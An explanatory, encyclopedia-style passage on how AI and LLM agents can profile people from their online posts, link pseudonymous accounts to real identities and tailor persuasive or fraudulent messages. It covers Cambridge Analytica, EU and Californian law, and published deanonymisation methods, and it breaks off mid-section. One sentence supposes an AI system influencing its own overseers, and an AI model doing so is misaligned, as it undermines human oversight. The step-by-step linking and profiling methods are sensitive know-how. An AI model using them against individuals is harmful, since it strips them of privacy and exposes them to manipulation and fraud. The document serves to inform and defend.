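# AI profiling of individuals from their online histories for persuasion and trust-building

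## What profiling from online histories is, and how it became an AI question

Profiling from online histories is the practice of working out what a person is like from what they have left online, usually to influence them. The profiler starts with an *archive*, the posts, comments, photos or chats that someone has left on public sites or with a service, and produces a *profile*, a summary of what the archive states or implies about its author. Advertisers and political campaigns were making profiles well before modern AI. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that read and write language, changed the work because they can read years of someone's comments in minutes, write messages for that person alone, and continue the conversation when they reply.

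Wendy, an invented example, is 46 and posts on a hobby forum under a pseudonym. Over six years she has complained about the 7:14 train, asked other members how they cope with a father who has Parkinson's disease, shared photographs of the moths she traps in her garden, and written three angry posts about an energy supplier that billed her twice. One of the moth photographs also appears on an account in her own name. Each post is harmless by itself, but together they let a stranger work out roughly where she lives, guess that she is probably very worried about her father, and befriend her by talking about moths or sharing her anger at the energy supplier.

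### The six steps

Using such an archive against its author takes up to six steps, each working on what the step before it produced.

| Step | Takes in | Hands on | In Wendy's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Public pages, bought data or a service's own records | An archive | Six years of forum posts |
| Link | The archive, plus other accounts and records | A larger archive, perhaps with a real name | The moth photograph ties the forum account to the named one |
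| Infer | The archive | A profile | Lives near one railway line, looks after her father, resents her supplier |
| Tailor | The profile and a goal | A message for one recipient | An offer of help with the disputed bill |
| Build trust | Messages and her replies | A relationship, and a fuller profile | Weeks of talk about moths and hospital visits |
| Exploit | The trust | An action by the recipient | She sends her bank details to receive a "refund" |

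*Deanonymisation* is linking a pseudonymous account to a real person, or to another account of the same person. *Attribute inference* is guessing a fact or trait that a person did not state. *Personalisation* is changing a message to fit its recipient. Researchers measure its effect against a *generic message*, written without any information about the recipient.

Not every scheme needs all six steps. A company that runs a chatbot already holds its users' conversations, so it has little to collect or link, and a one-off fraudulent email skips the step of slowly building trust. Mistakes in one step also affect the later ones. If the linking step attaches the wrong named account to Wendy's forum posts, the profile mixes two people, and a message based on it may confuse her more than it persuades her.

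### Persuasion and manipulation

Personalising a message to Wendy does not necessarily wrong her. A carers' charity might read her posts and write to tell her about a grant she qualifies for. A stranger might use the same information to exploit her guilt, writing that a good daughter would not leave her father waiting and that the offer closes tonight.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, puts both cases under *persuasion*, meaning any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Within this category, *rational persuasion* has open goals, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. *Manipulation* deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means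 causing a false belief on purpose, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly restricts a person's choices. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses the terms differently, with manipulation overlapping with persuasion but not a subcategory of it.

*Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. To target a weakness, manipulators have to know or guess that it exists, and a profile of the person can help them guess.

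Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) makes clear. On one influential view, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. That fits Wendy's case well, since she does not know that her new friend has read six years of her posts. But most people would also call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, and those happen openly. Rival accounts treat manipulation as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion, and each misses cases that the other covers. Joel Rudinow combined the two in 1978, defining manipulation as working by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. By that definition, the stranger's message would be manipulative even if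 Wendy saw exactly what he was doing. Calling every non-rational influence manipulation would be too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview.

The dispute affects what researchers measure. Akbulut and colleagues separate *process harm*, the wrong done to a person's reasoning whether or not the attempt succeeds, from *outcome harm*, a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. As proxies, they counted manipulative cues in a model's messages for process harm and measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed. An experiment in which an AI system changes people's minds therefore does not by itself show manipulation, since good arguments also change minds. The law can apply a different test. The European Union's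 AI Act prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities only where the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

### Trust

The last two steps of the chain depend on trust, which is more than reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a person who trusts someone relies on them to be able and willing to do something, and accepts being vulnerable to them. An alarm clock that fails disappoints its owner but doesn't betray her, as a trusted friend could. Trust also tends to be limited to particular things, so Wendy may trust a forum acquaintance to identify a moth but not with her savings.

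Trust is useful to a swindler because it replaces checking. Psychologists often use a definition from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), which UC San Diego's *Trust* reproduces. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The definition doesn't require the other party to have real goodwill, so researchers can apply it to a chatbot as easily as to a person. *Exploitable trust* is the narrower case in which a person trusts enough to comply with a request that could harm them. Someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot, and rate it highly in a survey, without trusting it that much.

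### Four measures

Studies of the chain report their results in a handful of statistical terms.

*Precision* and *recall* apply to guesses that are either right or wrong, such as guesses about who owns an account. Precision is the share of guesses that are right. Recall is the share of findable targets that the guesser correctly identifies. Suppose 50 pseudonymous accounts belong to people who also have a findable account in their own name. A program names an owner for 20 of the 50 and gets 18 right. Its precision is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its recall is 18 out of 50, or 36%. Setting the program to answer only when it is nearly certain will usually raise precision and lower recall.

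*Correlation* describes how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Suppose that predictions of people's outgoingness have a correlation of 0.3 with their scores on a questionnaire. If both sets of numbers follow the usual bell curve, the predictions will place about 60 people in 100 in the correct half, more outgoing or less, compared with 50 for a coin toss. That edge may be worth something to an advertiser buying a million views, but it is a poor reason to believe anything about one person, such as Wendy.

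*Percentage points* measure the difference between two percentages. If 4 people in 100 click on a generic message and 6 in 100 click on a personalised one, the rise is 2 percentage points, which is a 50% increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked with AI systems and by 9 after they talked with other people. The difference sounds much smaller when reported as 8 percentage points than as "nearly twice the effect".

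### Psychographics and Cambridge Analytica

Pollsters have long divided voters into segments by sex, age, income and education, according to IMD's *Psychographics*. Psychographics divides people by attitudes, interests and personality instead. The usual personality model is the Big Five, which scores a person on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Questionnaires can measure these traits, but a campaign cannot expect a whole electorate to complete one.

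Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, at the University of Cambridge, found a way round this by using the pages people "liked" on Facebook. People who liked Lady Gaga, for instance, tended to be extroverts. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers could judge someone's traits more accurately than a coworker could with ten likes, and more accurately than a close friend could with 70.

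Cambridge Analytica, a data firm formed in December 2013 as part of the British SCL Group, wanted to sell this kind of profiling to American campaigns. Phillips describes what followed in *Opinion of the Commission*, written for the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. (The firm was bankrupt by then and never contested the facts.) Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist, had a Facebook app that was still covered by older, looser access rules. In 2014 a survey company paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and let the app read their profiles. Half of them refused at first, so the app told them it would not download their names or anything else identifiable, but it then collected their Facebook IDs. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people took part, and through them the app also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had not consented. Kogan trained an algorithm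 on the participants' answers and likes, then used it to score the friends. He generally needed at least ten likes to be confident in a score. His company then matched the scores to US voter records.

These were the first three steps of the chain, done on a large scale. For the fourth step, the firm added predicted scores for partisanship and other traits, and used them to find clusters of similar people that a campaign could target with ads.

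Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed the firm had profiled the personality of every adult in the United States, 220 million people, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team That People Are Freaking Out About*. Mother Jones reported that on stage he credited the firm's methods with making Ted Cruz a serious presidential contender. Undercover footage showed the firm's executives taking credit for Donald Trump's 2016 victory. The firm then said it had never claimed this and called the idea "patently absurd", according to The Week's *In undercover video, Cambridge Analytica executives take credit for Trump's 2016 victory*.

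The most thorough investigation of the firm was by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) judged that the firm may have exaggerated in advertising over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. One list of the firm's data showed ten psychographic data points on each of 30 million people, alongside much larger files of ordinary consumer data. The methods were mostly standard ones from free software libraries. Predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data than for those in it, and some of the firm's staff doubted the processing and worried about their bosses' public statements. The ICO concluded that the Facebook data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because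 the data Kogan passed on was about American voters.

Kogan himself was harsher about the scores. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, Kogan (2018) estimated that they were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. He did not explain how close a score had to be to count as right, so these figures are hard to interpret. He also made a more informative comparison, saying that the scores beat random guessing but did worse than assuming that everybody is average. Both can be true. If error is the average squared distance from the truth, scaled so that calling everyone average has an error of 1, then random scores with the same average and spread as the true scores have an error of 2. Scores with that same average and spread that correlate at 0.3 with the truth have an error of 2 × (1 − 0.3), or 1.4, which is better than random guessing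 but worse than calling everyone average. In AdExchanger's *Kogan*, he said that such data could show trends in large groups, but "for any one person, it simply doesn't work."

By 2018, he and the firm both had good reason to play the project down. MIT Technology Review noted that the firm was by then describing its own results as "just above random guessing". Before the scandal, they had reason to exaggerate the results to impress customers. The ICO's findings are stronger evidence because they come from seized material, and they also suggest that accuracy was low.

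There is much less evidence on whether any of this moved votes. Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Quite What It Claimed to Be* (2018) reports that executives had admitted the Trump campaign did not use the firm's psychographics, and BuzzFeed News's interviews with 13 insiders suggested the same. In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), given to the US Senate, Kogan said there was almost no chance that his data could have helped a campaign, because Facebook's own advertising tools did the job better. The ICO suspected that some of the data reached campaigns, but could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific part of a campaign had used it. The best-known case of psychological profiling is therefore a proven case of collecting and linking people's data without their informed consent, but it did not test whether profiling persuades anyone.

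### What language models changed

Cambridge Analytica's version of the chain ended with an advertisement. Kogan's algorithm used only lists of likes, so it could not have profiled Wendy, who has never liked a page. It needed hundreds of thousands of paid survey answers before it could score anybody. Even with the scores, people still had to write the advertisements, which went to clusters of voters who could not reply.

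An LLM removes most of these limits. It can read ordinary prose, including the post in which Wendy mentions in passing that she missed a moth evening because of her father's appointment. It can also write a message just for her. By 2024, AI could already combine profiling and writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces an example, a phishing email (a fraudulent message meant to get a click) that one LLM wrote from an AI-written profile of its target. An *agent*, an LLM set up to take many steps by itself, can also do the searching.

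Salespeople and confidence tricksters have always adapted what they say to the person in front of them, but each could deal with only so many people in a day. AI can do this with far more people, which matters as much as how skilfully it does it. Jacob Teeny, a marketing professor who reviewed the field with Sandra Matz, calls this change "the industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). He says a chatbot can adjust its tone, and even its arguments, as the other person responds, and that people often write to chatbots as they would to a confidant. The conversation is therefore both a way of reaching someone and a new record of them, often more intimate than anything they would post in public. Some chatbots keep part of it as *assistant memory*, facts about a user that they store and reuse in later conversations. For now, Teeny thinks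 AI is more useful for choosing whom to show an advertisement than for personalising what it says, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much personalising a message adds.

Four kinds of actor could run the chain. Criminals could use it to get money or sensitive information, and political or state operators to shift opinions or votes. Companies that run chatbots could use it to sell things or keep people talking. The fourth is an AI system pursuing its own aims, which might try to influence the people who are supposed to oversee it. Some would start with more information than others. A criminal who has picked out Wendy's forum account must first gather her posts and find out who she is, while the company whose chatbot she asks about her father's medication already has that conversation, under the name on her account.

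## Which posts can be collected, and what the law allows

How much a stranger can learn about Wendy depends partly on who has copied her posts, because copies often outlast the originals. Her moth photographs and complaints about the 7:14 are on the forum's server, but a web crawler may also have saved them, and an AI developer may have trained a model on them.

### Where an archive comes from

| Source | Who can reach it | How complete it is | What deletion by the author does |
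|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Anyone, or anyone with an account | Whatever is still up | Removes the original but not other people's copies |
| Bulk archives and web crawls | Anyone with enough storage and some skill | Nearly complete for a few sites and years, patchy elsewhere | Usually nothing |
| Data brokers | Paying customers | Strong on names, addresses and movements, weak on a person's own words | Nothing, unless the law lets the person make the broker delete too |
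| Leaked data | Whoever finds or buys it | Whatever the thieves copied | Nothing after the theft |
| Model training data | The developer; users can get only fragments out of the model | Outsiders rarely know | Nothing to a model that has already trained on it |
| Chat histories and assistant memory | The AI service, and anyone who gets into the account | Everything the user typed | Removes most of it after a delay, with exceptions |

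An open forum usually shows visitors everything a member has written there. Bigger platforms give users a little more control. Reddit lets members hide posts from their profile page, but the posts stay visible in the discussions where they appeared. Closing a Reddit account removes the author's name from the posts but leaves the text up, so users who want the text removed have to delete their posts before closing the account.

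Even then, bulk copies may survive. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose data many AI developers have used for training, publishes a new snapshot of billions of web pages most months. It takes only a sample of each site, so it might have caught a few dozen of Wendy's posts and missed the rest. Pushshift, an archive built for researchers, covered Reddit far more thoroughly. It copied comments soon after users posted them, so it kept many that users later deleted. Reddit withdrew Pushshift's general access in 2023, but older copies still circulate. In 2025 Reddit also stopped the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from saving most of its pages, saying that AI companies were taking Reddit posts from the archive.

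Data brokers collect and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, and can supply facts that a pseudonymous forum member leaves out. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a notice from California's privacy regulator, lists home addresses, Social Security numbers, precise locations and reproductive health data among the information brokers may hold. Brokers sell some of this information to foreign actors and developers of generative AI. They must declare these sales in a public register, but the regulator has found false entries in it.

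A leak can expose private data that no crawler could reach. In 2020 a blackmailer with stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, emailed patients individually and demanded money to keep their therapy notes private. By then patients could not have protected themselves by deleting anything, but fewer notes would have been stolen if the company had kept fewer.

To find out about one person, a profiler would do much better to give a model that person's forum posts to read than to rely on what the model memorised in training. Models do reproduce some of their training text word for word, and in 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output a real person's name, address and phone number. But models mostly memorise text that occurs many times, and Wendy's posts probably occur once or twice.

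A person's fullest archive is often their chat history with an AI service. Outsiders can see it if they break in, if a court orders the company to hand it over, or if the user shares a conversation by public link. Deleting a chat usually removes it, but not always. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so memories saved from a conversation can remain after the user deletes it. In May 2025, a US court also ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order stopped applying to newly deleted chats that September.

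These sources contain much more about some people than others. Someone who has read a forum for ten years without posting has almost no public archive, but may have told a chatbot a great deal about themselves.

### Limits on collecting in bulk

Until 2023, researchers and companies could download large numbers of posts from Twitter (now X) and Reddit cheaply or for free through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets software request data directly. Both companies then began charging for heavy use. Platforms also set rate limits, which cap how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, and login walls, which hide pages from anyone without an account. Some use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people but hard for programs. Many sites also have a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid but doesn't block access to them.

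All of this hinders someone collecting from millions of people much more than someone interested only in Wendy. Suppose she has written 2,000 posts and the forum shows 20 to a page. A program that opened one page every ten seconds, slow enough to stay under most rate limits, would finish in 17 minutes. At the same speed, collecting that many posts from each of a million members would take nearly 32 years.

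Platforms have gone to court to defend these limits, with mixed results. Two rulings favoured scrapers, people who collect web pages automatically. In 2022 a US appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law, and in 2024 a judge found that Meta's terms of use did not forbid scraping by logged-out visitors. The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 therefore rely mainly on other arguments.

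Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in a California court in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments for training without permission. Anthropic said it disagreed and would defend itself "vigorously", according to Fortune (2025), and had the case moved to federal court. In March 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found federal copyright law did not displace Reddit's claims because they concern broken contract terms, technical trespass and interference with Reddit's privacy promises to its users. The judge did not decide whether Anthropic had done what Reddit alleged.

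In its other big case, filed in October 2025, Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping search results, along with the AI search engine Perplexity and two other companies. It alleged that they had taken Reddit posts from Google's results pages by getting past Google's defences against bots. Reddit (2025) said in its complaint that Perplexity's citations of Reddit had increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity answered that merely buying scraped data is not illegal.

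The main claim rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. In December 2025, a court ruled in a case against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt does not count as breaking a lock, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025). Bot detection may be different. On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead. The two companies had argued that Google's system couldn't be a lock because any human could read the same pages. The judge compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents and stays shut for other visitors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He ruled only that the claims are plausible, and a different judge had dismissed a very similar suit by Google less than two weeks earlier. Google had said only that it held licences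 for the content, whereas Reddit described the terms of its licence in detail.

According to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026), one of those terms, which matters to people like Wendy, requires Reddit's licensed partners to delete posts when users remove them. Scrapers have not agreed to do so. Engelmayer accepted that bypassing the deletion feature could damage Reddit's reputation, since the feature helps people to talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and mental health. But the suits concern injuries to the platforms from automated collection on a very large scale, so they give Wendy no remedy against a stranger who reads the forum in a browser.

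### What the GDPR says about profiles

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it doesn't matter which website the data came from. A post is still personal data even if it is public, or if Wendy wrote it under a pseudonym that someone could reasonably trace to her. *Profiling* means processing such data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, interests, behaviour or finances. An LLM that reads six years of posts and writes a character sketch plainly does that.

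The GDPR allows profiling, but the profiler needs one of six legal grounds. Companies that have not asked for consent usually rely on "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests and rights of the person being profiled. Anyone who gets data about a person from another source must normally tell that person within a month. People can ask for a copy of their data and object to its use. If they object to its use for direct marketing, the company must stop. The GDPR does not cover purely personal activity, such as reading a neighbour's posts out of curiosity.

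Stricter rules cover the "special categories" of data, which include health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Processing such data requires a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which could apply to what Wendy has chosen to post about her own health. It would not obviously apply to her posts about her father's Parkinson's disease, because he did not make that public himself.

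But much of a profile is guesswork. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that made officials' declarations of interests public, including the names of their partners. The court held that the stricter rules covered these names, though they aren't sensitive in themselves, because a reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation from them. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it added that these rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct. So if a company infers that Wendy is depressed from her complaints about trains and her night-time posts, it is handling health data even if she is well.

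The special categories leave out much of what a manipulator would want to know. Only the ordinary rules protect information about a person's loneliness, gullibility or grudge against an energy supplier. The same is true of the Big Five personality traits, unless they amount to information about health.

In a third ruling, in October 2024, the court held that Meta could not target advertising using all the personal data it had gathered without limiting how long it used the data and which types it used. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who brought the case, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered outside its platform, to choose advertisements for him.

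These rules may soon become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might not count even if someone could use it to identify a person. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026. They did agree to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

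The campaign group noyb, founded by Schrems, is scathing about this. According to its *AI* (2026), the new Article 88bis would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI", including chats and social media posts from decades ago. The text mentions people's right to object and companies' duty to protect data, but noyb points out that both already exist. Its reading may be the most pessimistic one, but "in the context of AI" is a broad phrase that might well cover LLM profiling of the kind in Wendy's case. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to settle its own position before the final negotiations can start, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found its political camps still far apart in October.

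### Bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act deals with what someone does with a profile. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited two kinds of manipulation. (A separate omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not these, according to the law firm Cooley.)

The first ban has four conditions, which European Commission guidelines explain in detail. Someone must supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission's examples include a system that writes highly persuasive messages based on an individual's personal data and a companion app that makes its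 users emotionally dependent, but both count only if the harm is significant.

The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, such as when a chatbot picks up manipulative habits in training. A provider has a defence if the behaviour is incidental and it took proper precautions. Regulators will normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but when the manipulation is very personalised, they may consider the particular person instead. That helps Wendy, because a message about moths and hospital visits might not sway the average person.

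The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission takes "situation" to mean membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty, rather than a circumstance particular to one person. Wendy's father would qualify because he is elderly and ill. Wendy is 46 and healthy, so the second ban probably wouldn't cover an AI system that exploited her guilt about him, though the first might.

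A fake refund that empties her bank account would meet all four conditions of the first ban. A chatbot that flatters her into paying for a subscription she does not need probably would not, because the loss is small. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the threshold high and parts of the test highly subjective. It also points out that political profiling could meet the test in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, a "significant effect" on someone, without causing significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so large.

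Political advertising has stricter rules. Under an EU regulation that has applied since October 2025, advertisers may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if the data came from the people themselves and they explicitly agreed to that use. Even then, advertisers may not profile people using the special categories of data. Cambridge Analytica's method would break both rules, because the Facebook friends had not agreed and the firm's partisanship scores were guesses about political opinions. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. The regulation does not cover views people express in a personal capacity, so an influence operation that poses as ordinary citizens may escape notice until someone finds out who runs it.

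### Duties to reveal that a chatbot is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The Act makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

California has had a narrower rule since 2019, which forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Newer state laws cover companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires a reminder, at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues, that the companion is not human. California's followed in January 2026 and requires a notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable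 person might think otherwise, with extra reminders for users the company knows are children. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. Californians harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only the state attorney general can enforce New York's law.

New York's definition of a companion includes remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, but neither law limits what a company may infer from those conversations. Both laws ensure that Wendy knows she is confiding in a machine, which may not matter much if she already knows and likes it anyway.

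### Deleting data in California

California's general privacy law gives residents the right to see and delete the personal information that larger businesses hold about them, and to stop its sale. Unlike the GDPR, it mostly excludes what people have made public themselves, so it would do little to protect open forum posts. But it does cover profiles, because the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the inferences a business draws about someone to build a profile are personal information, even if they come from public sources.

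The right to delete was of little use against data brokers, because few people know which brokers have their details. In January 2026 California opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one request to more than 600 brokers. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describes the process. A resident enters details such as a name and email address, which the system scrambles into codes. Since 1 August, brokers have had to download these codes, scramble their own records the same way, and look for matches. They must delete what they find within 45 days, and delete it again if they reacquire it. Social media history and inferences are among the types of data eligible for deletion, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*.

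The weak point is matching a request to a broker's records. A broker's file on Wendy's forum pseudonym would not match her request unless it also contained something she had entered, such as her email address. If the details match several people, the broker may keep the data but can no longer sell it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse notes that brokers can also keep data that the law exempts, though they have to report how many requests they refuse and why. More than 500,000 people had signed up by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the state's population.

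A broker that fails to act on requests faces a fine of $200 per request per day, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, so ignoring 10,000 requests for 30 days could cost $60 million. Fines so far have been much smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports one of $36,400 for a Virginia broker that failed to register on time.

### A company that profiles its own users

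Suppose Wendy lives in the EU, and the company behind her chatbot starts using her conversations to decide which products to recommend to her. The company has to tell her, and it needs a legal ground for using them. If it uses the recommendations for direct marketing, she can make it stop. It would need explicit consent, or another exception, to use anything that reveals her health. Her father's illness is a harder case because he has never used the service. The AI Act's bans would probably not apply unless the recommendations did her serious harm. If she lived in California, she could ask the company to show her its inferences about her and to delete data. She would have to ask it directly, because DROP covers only businesses that have no direct relationship with her.

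The rules seem to influence companies that regulators can identify, locate and fine. When Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising in December 2025, it initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. Earlier that year, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no valid legal ground for processing users' data.

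What happens inside the service is harder to check. Cambridge Analytica kept its scores in files, which investigators could seize. While writing a reply, an LLM can infer that Wendy is anxious and adjust its tone, leaving no record of the inference beyond the conversation itself. If she then requested her data, she would get the chat and perhaps a few saved memories, and would have to guess what the LLM had inferred. Regulators can demand more, including internal tests and design documents, but they first need a reason to investigate.

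### An anonymous scammer abroad

The fake friend who wants Wendy's bank details breaks nearly every rule above. He has no legal ground for profiling her under the GDPR, which can apply to people outside the EU who monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and he conceals that an AI is writing his messages. He is also committing fraud, which was illegal long before these laws. None of this has much effect on him, because regulators can't track him down to impose a fine.

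Even if data protection authorities identify a scammer, they might not be able to make him pay a fine. The American company Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from billions of photographs scraped from the web. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined it €20 million or more. Clearview has no office in the EU, has argued that the GDPR does not apply to it, and has largely avoided paying. A scammer using a false name is harder to trace than a company with a known address, so he has little to fear from these authorities.

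In practice, the law affects him mostly through the businesses he relies on. A broker that has deleted Wendy's file cannot sell it to him, and a platform can close his account if somebody reports it. An AI company can refuse to serve him, though he may run a freely downloadable model on his own computer. The forum is unlikely to notice him while he is only reading. Wendy can make his work harder by deleting old posts she no longer needs, starting with the ones about her father and the photograph that also appears under her real name. This helps only if neither he nor anyone he can get them from has already copied them.

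## Linking pseudonymous accounts to a person

Someone who has copied all of Wendy's forum posts still has to find out who she is. The posts contain plenty of clues, since few people can live on her railway line, trap moths and have a father with Parkinson's disease. But until recently, a skilled person needed hours to identify someone from such clues, and hardly anyone would have spent that long on an ordinary member of a hobby forum.

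The American legal term for this protection is *practical obscurity*. The EU's Court of Justice relied on a similar idea in 2014, when it ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) explains that a search engine can interfere with someone's privacy by gathering scattered facts about them, even if every fact is already public.

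### The Netflix Prize attack

Researchers had automated the matching long before LLMs, but only for structured data. In October 2006, Netflix published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, with their names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that removing the names did little to protect the subscribers.

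The attacker knows a few films the target has rated, with approximate scores and dates. A program compares this information with every record in the dataset and gives points for each film where the score and date are close. Obscure films count for more. Each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of its number of ratings, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program returns the best-scoring record only if its score is well above the runner-up's, and otherwise reports no match. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates off by up to two weeks, an attacker could single out 99% of the records.

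That figure comes from simulations that drew the attacker's knowledge from the dataset itself. To test the attack on real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov searched the Netflix data for a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two. The matches were extremely strong, and one person's private ratings suggested their politics, but two matches don't show how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

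The method needs structured data because the program has to compare the same fields across datasets, such as the films, scores and dates that Netflix and IMDb both store. Wendy's forum posts are prose, so somebody would have to decide which facts mattered, search 2,000 posts for them, and then look for the same facts about every person she might be.

LLMs can do that reading, and some can do the matching too. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave two models a version of the Netflix puzzle with 1,000 records and only general instructions in plain English. With two slightly inaccurate ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, both models and the older method were nearly always right.

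Ko and colleagues also gave an agent with web access 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, with no list of candidates to choose from. The agent made 10 identifications that the researchers could corroborate. The researchers had chosen histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or hobbies, so most AOL users would have been harder to identify.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

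The largest tests on ordinary prose are in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026). Their method has four stages.

The first is to *extract* facts. An LLM reads an account's posts, ignores those that reveal nothing about the author, and summarises the rest. Lasting facts are the most useful. Wendy's moth trap may well come up in something she writes elsewhere, but her billing dispute probably won't.

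The next step is the *search*. A program turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. "Runs a moth trap" and "records nocturnal insects" would have similar embeddings even though they share no words. Comparing embeddings takes little computing power, so a computer can quickly pick the closest 15 or 100 candidates out of tens of thousands.

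The closest candidate is often the wrong person. In one of the Reddit experiments, the search ranked the right account first for only about 60% of targets, but in the top 15 for about 80%. An LLM therefore has to reason about the shortlist. It might reject one moth enthusiast because she lives in the wrong part of the country.

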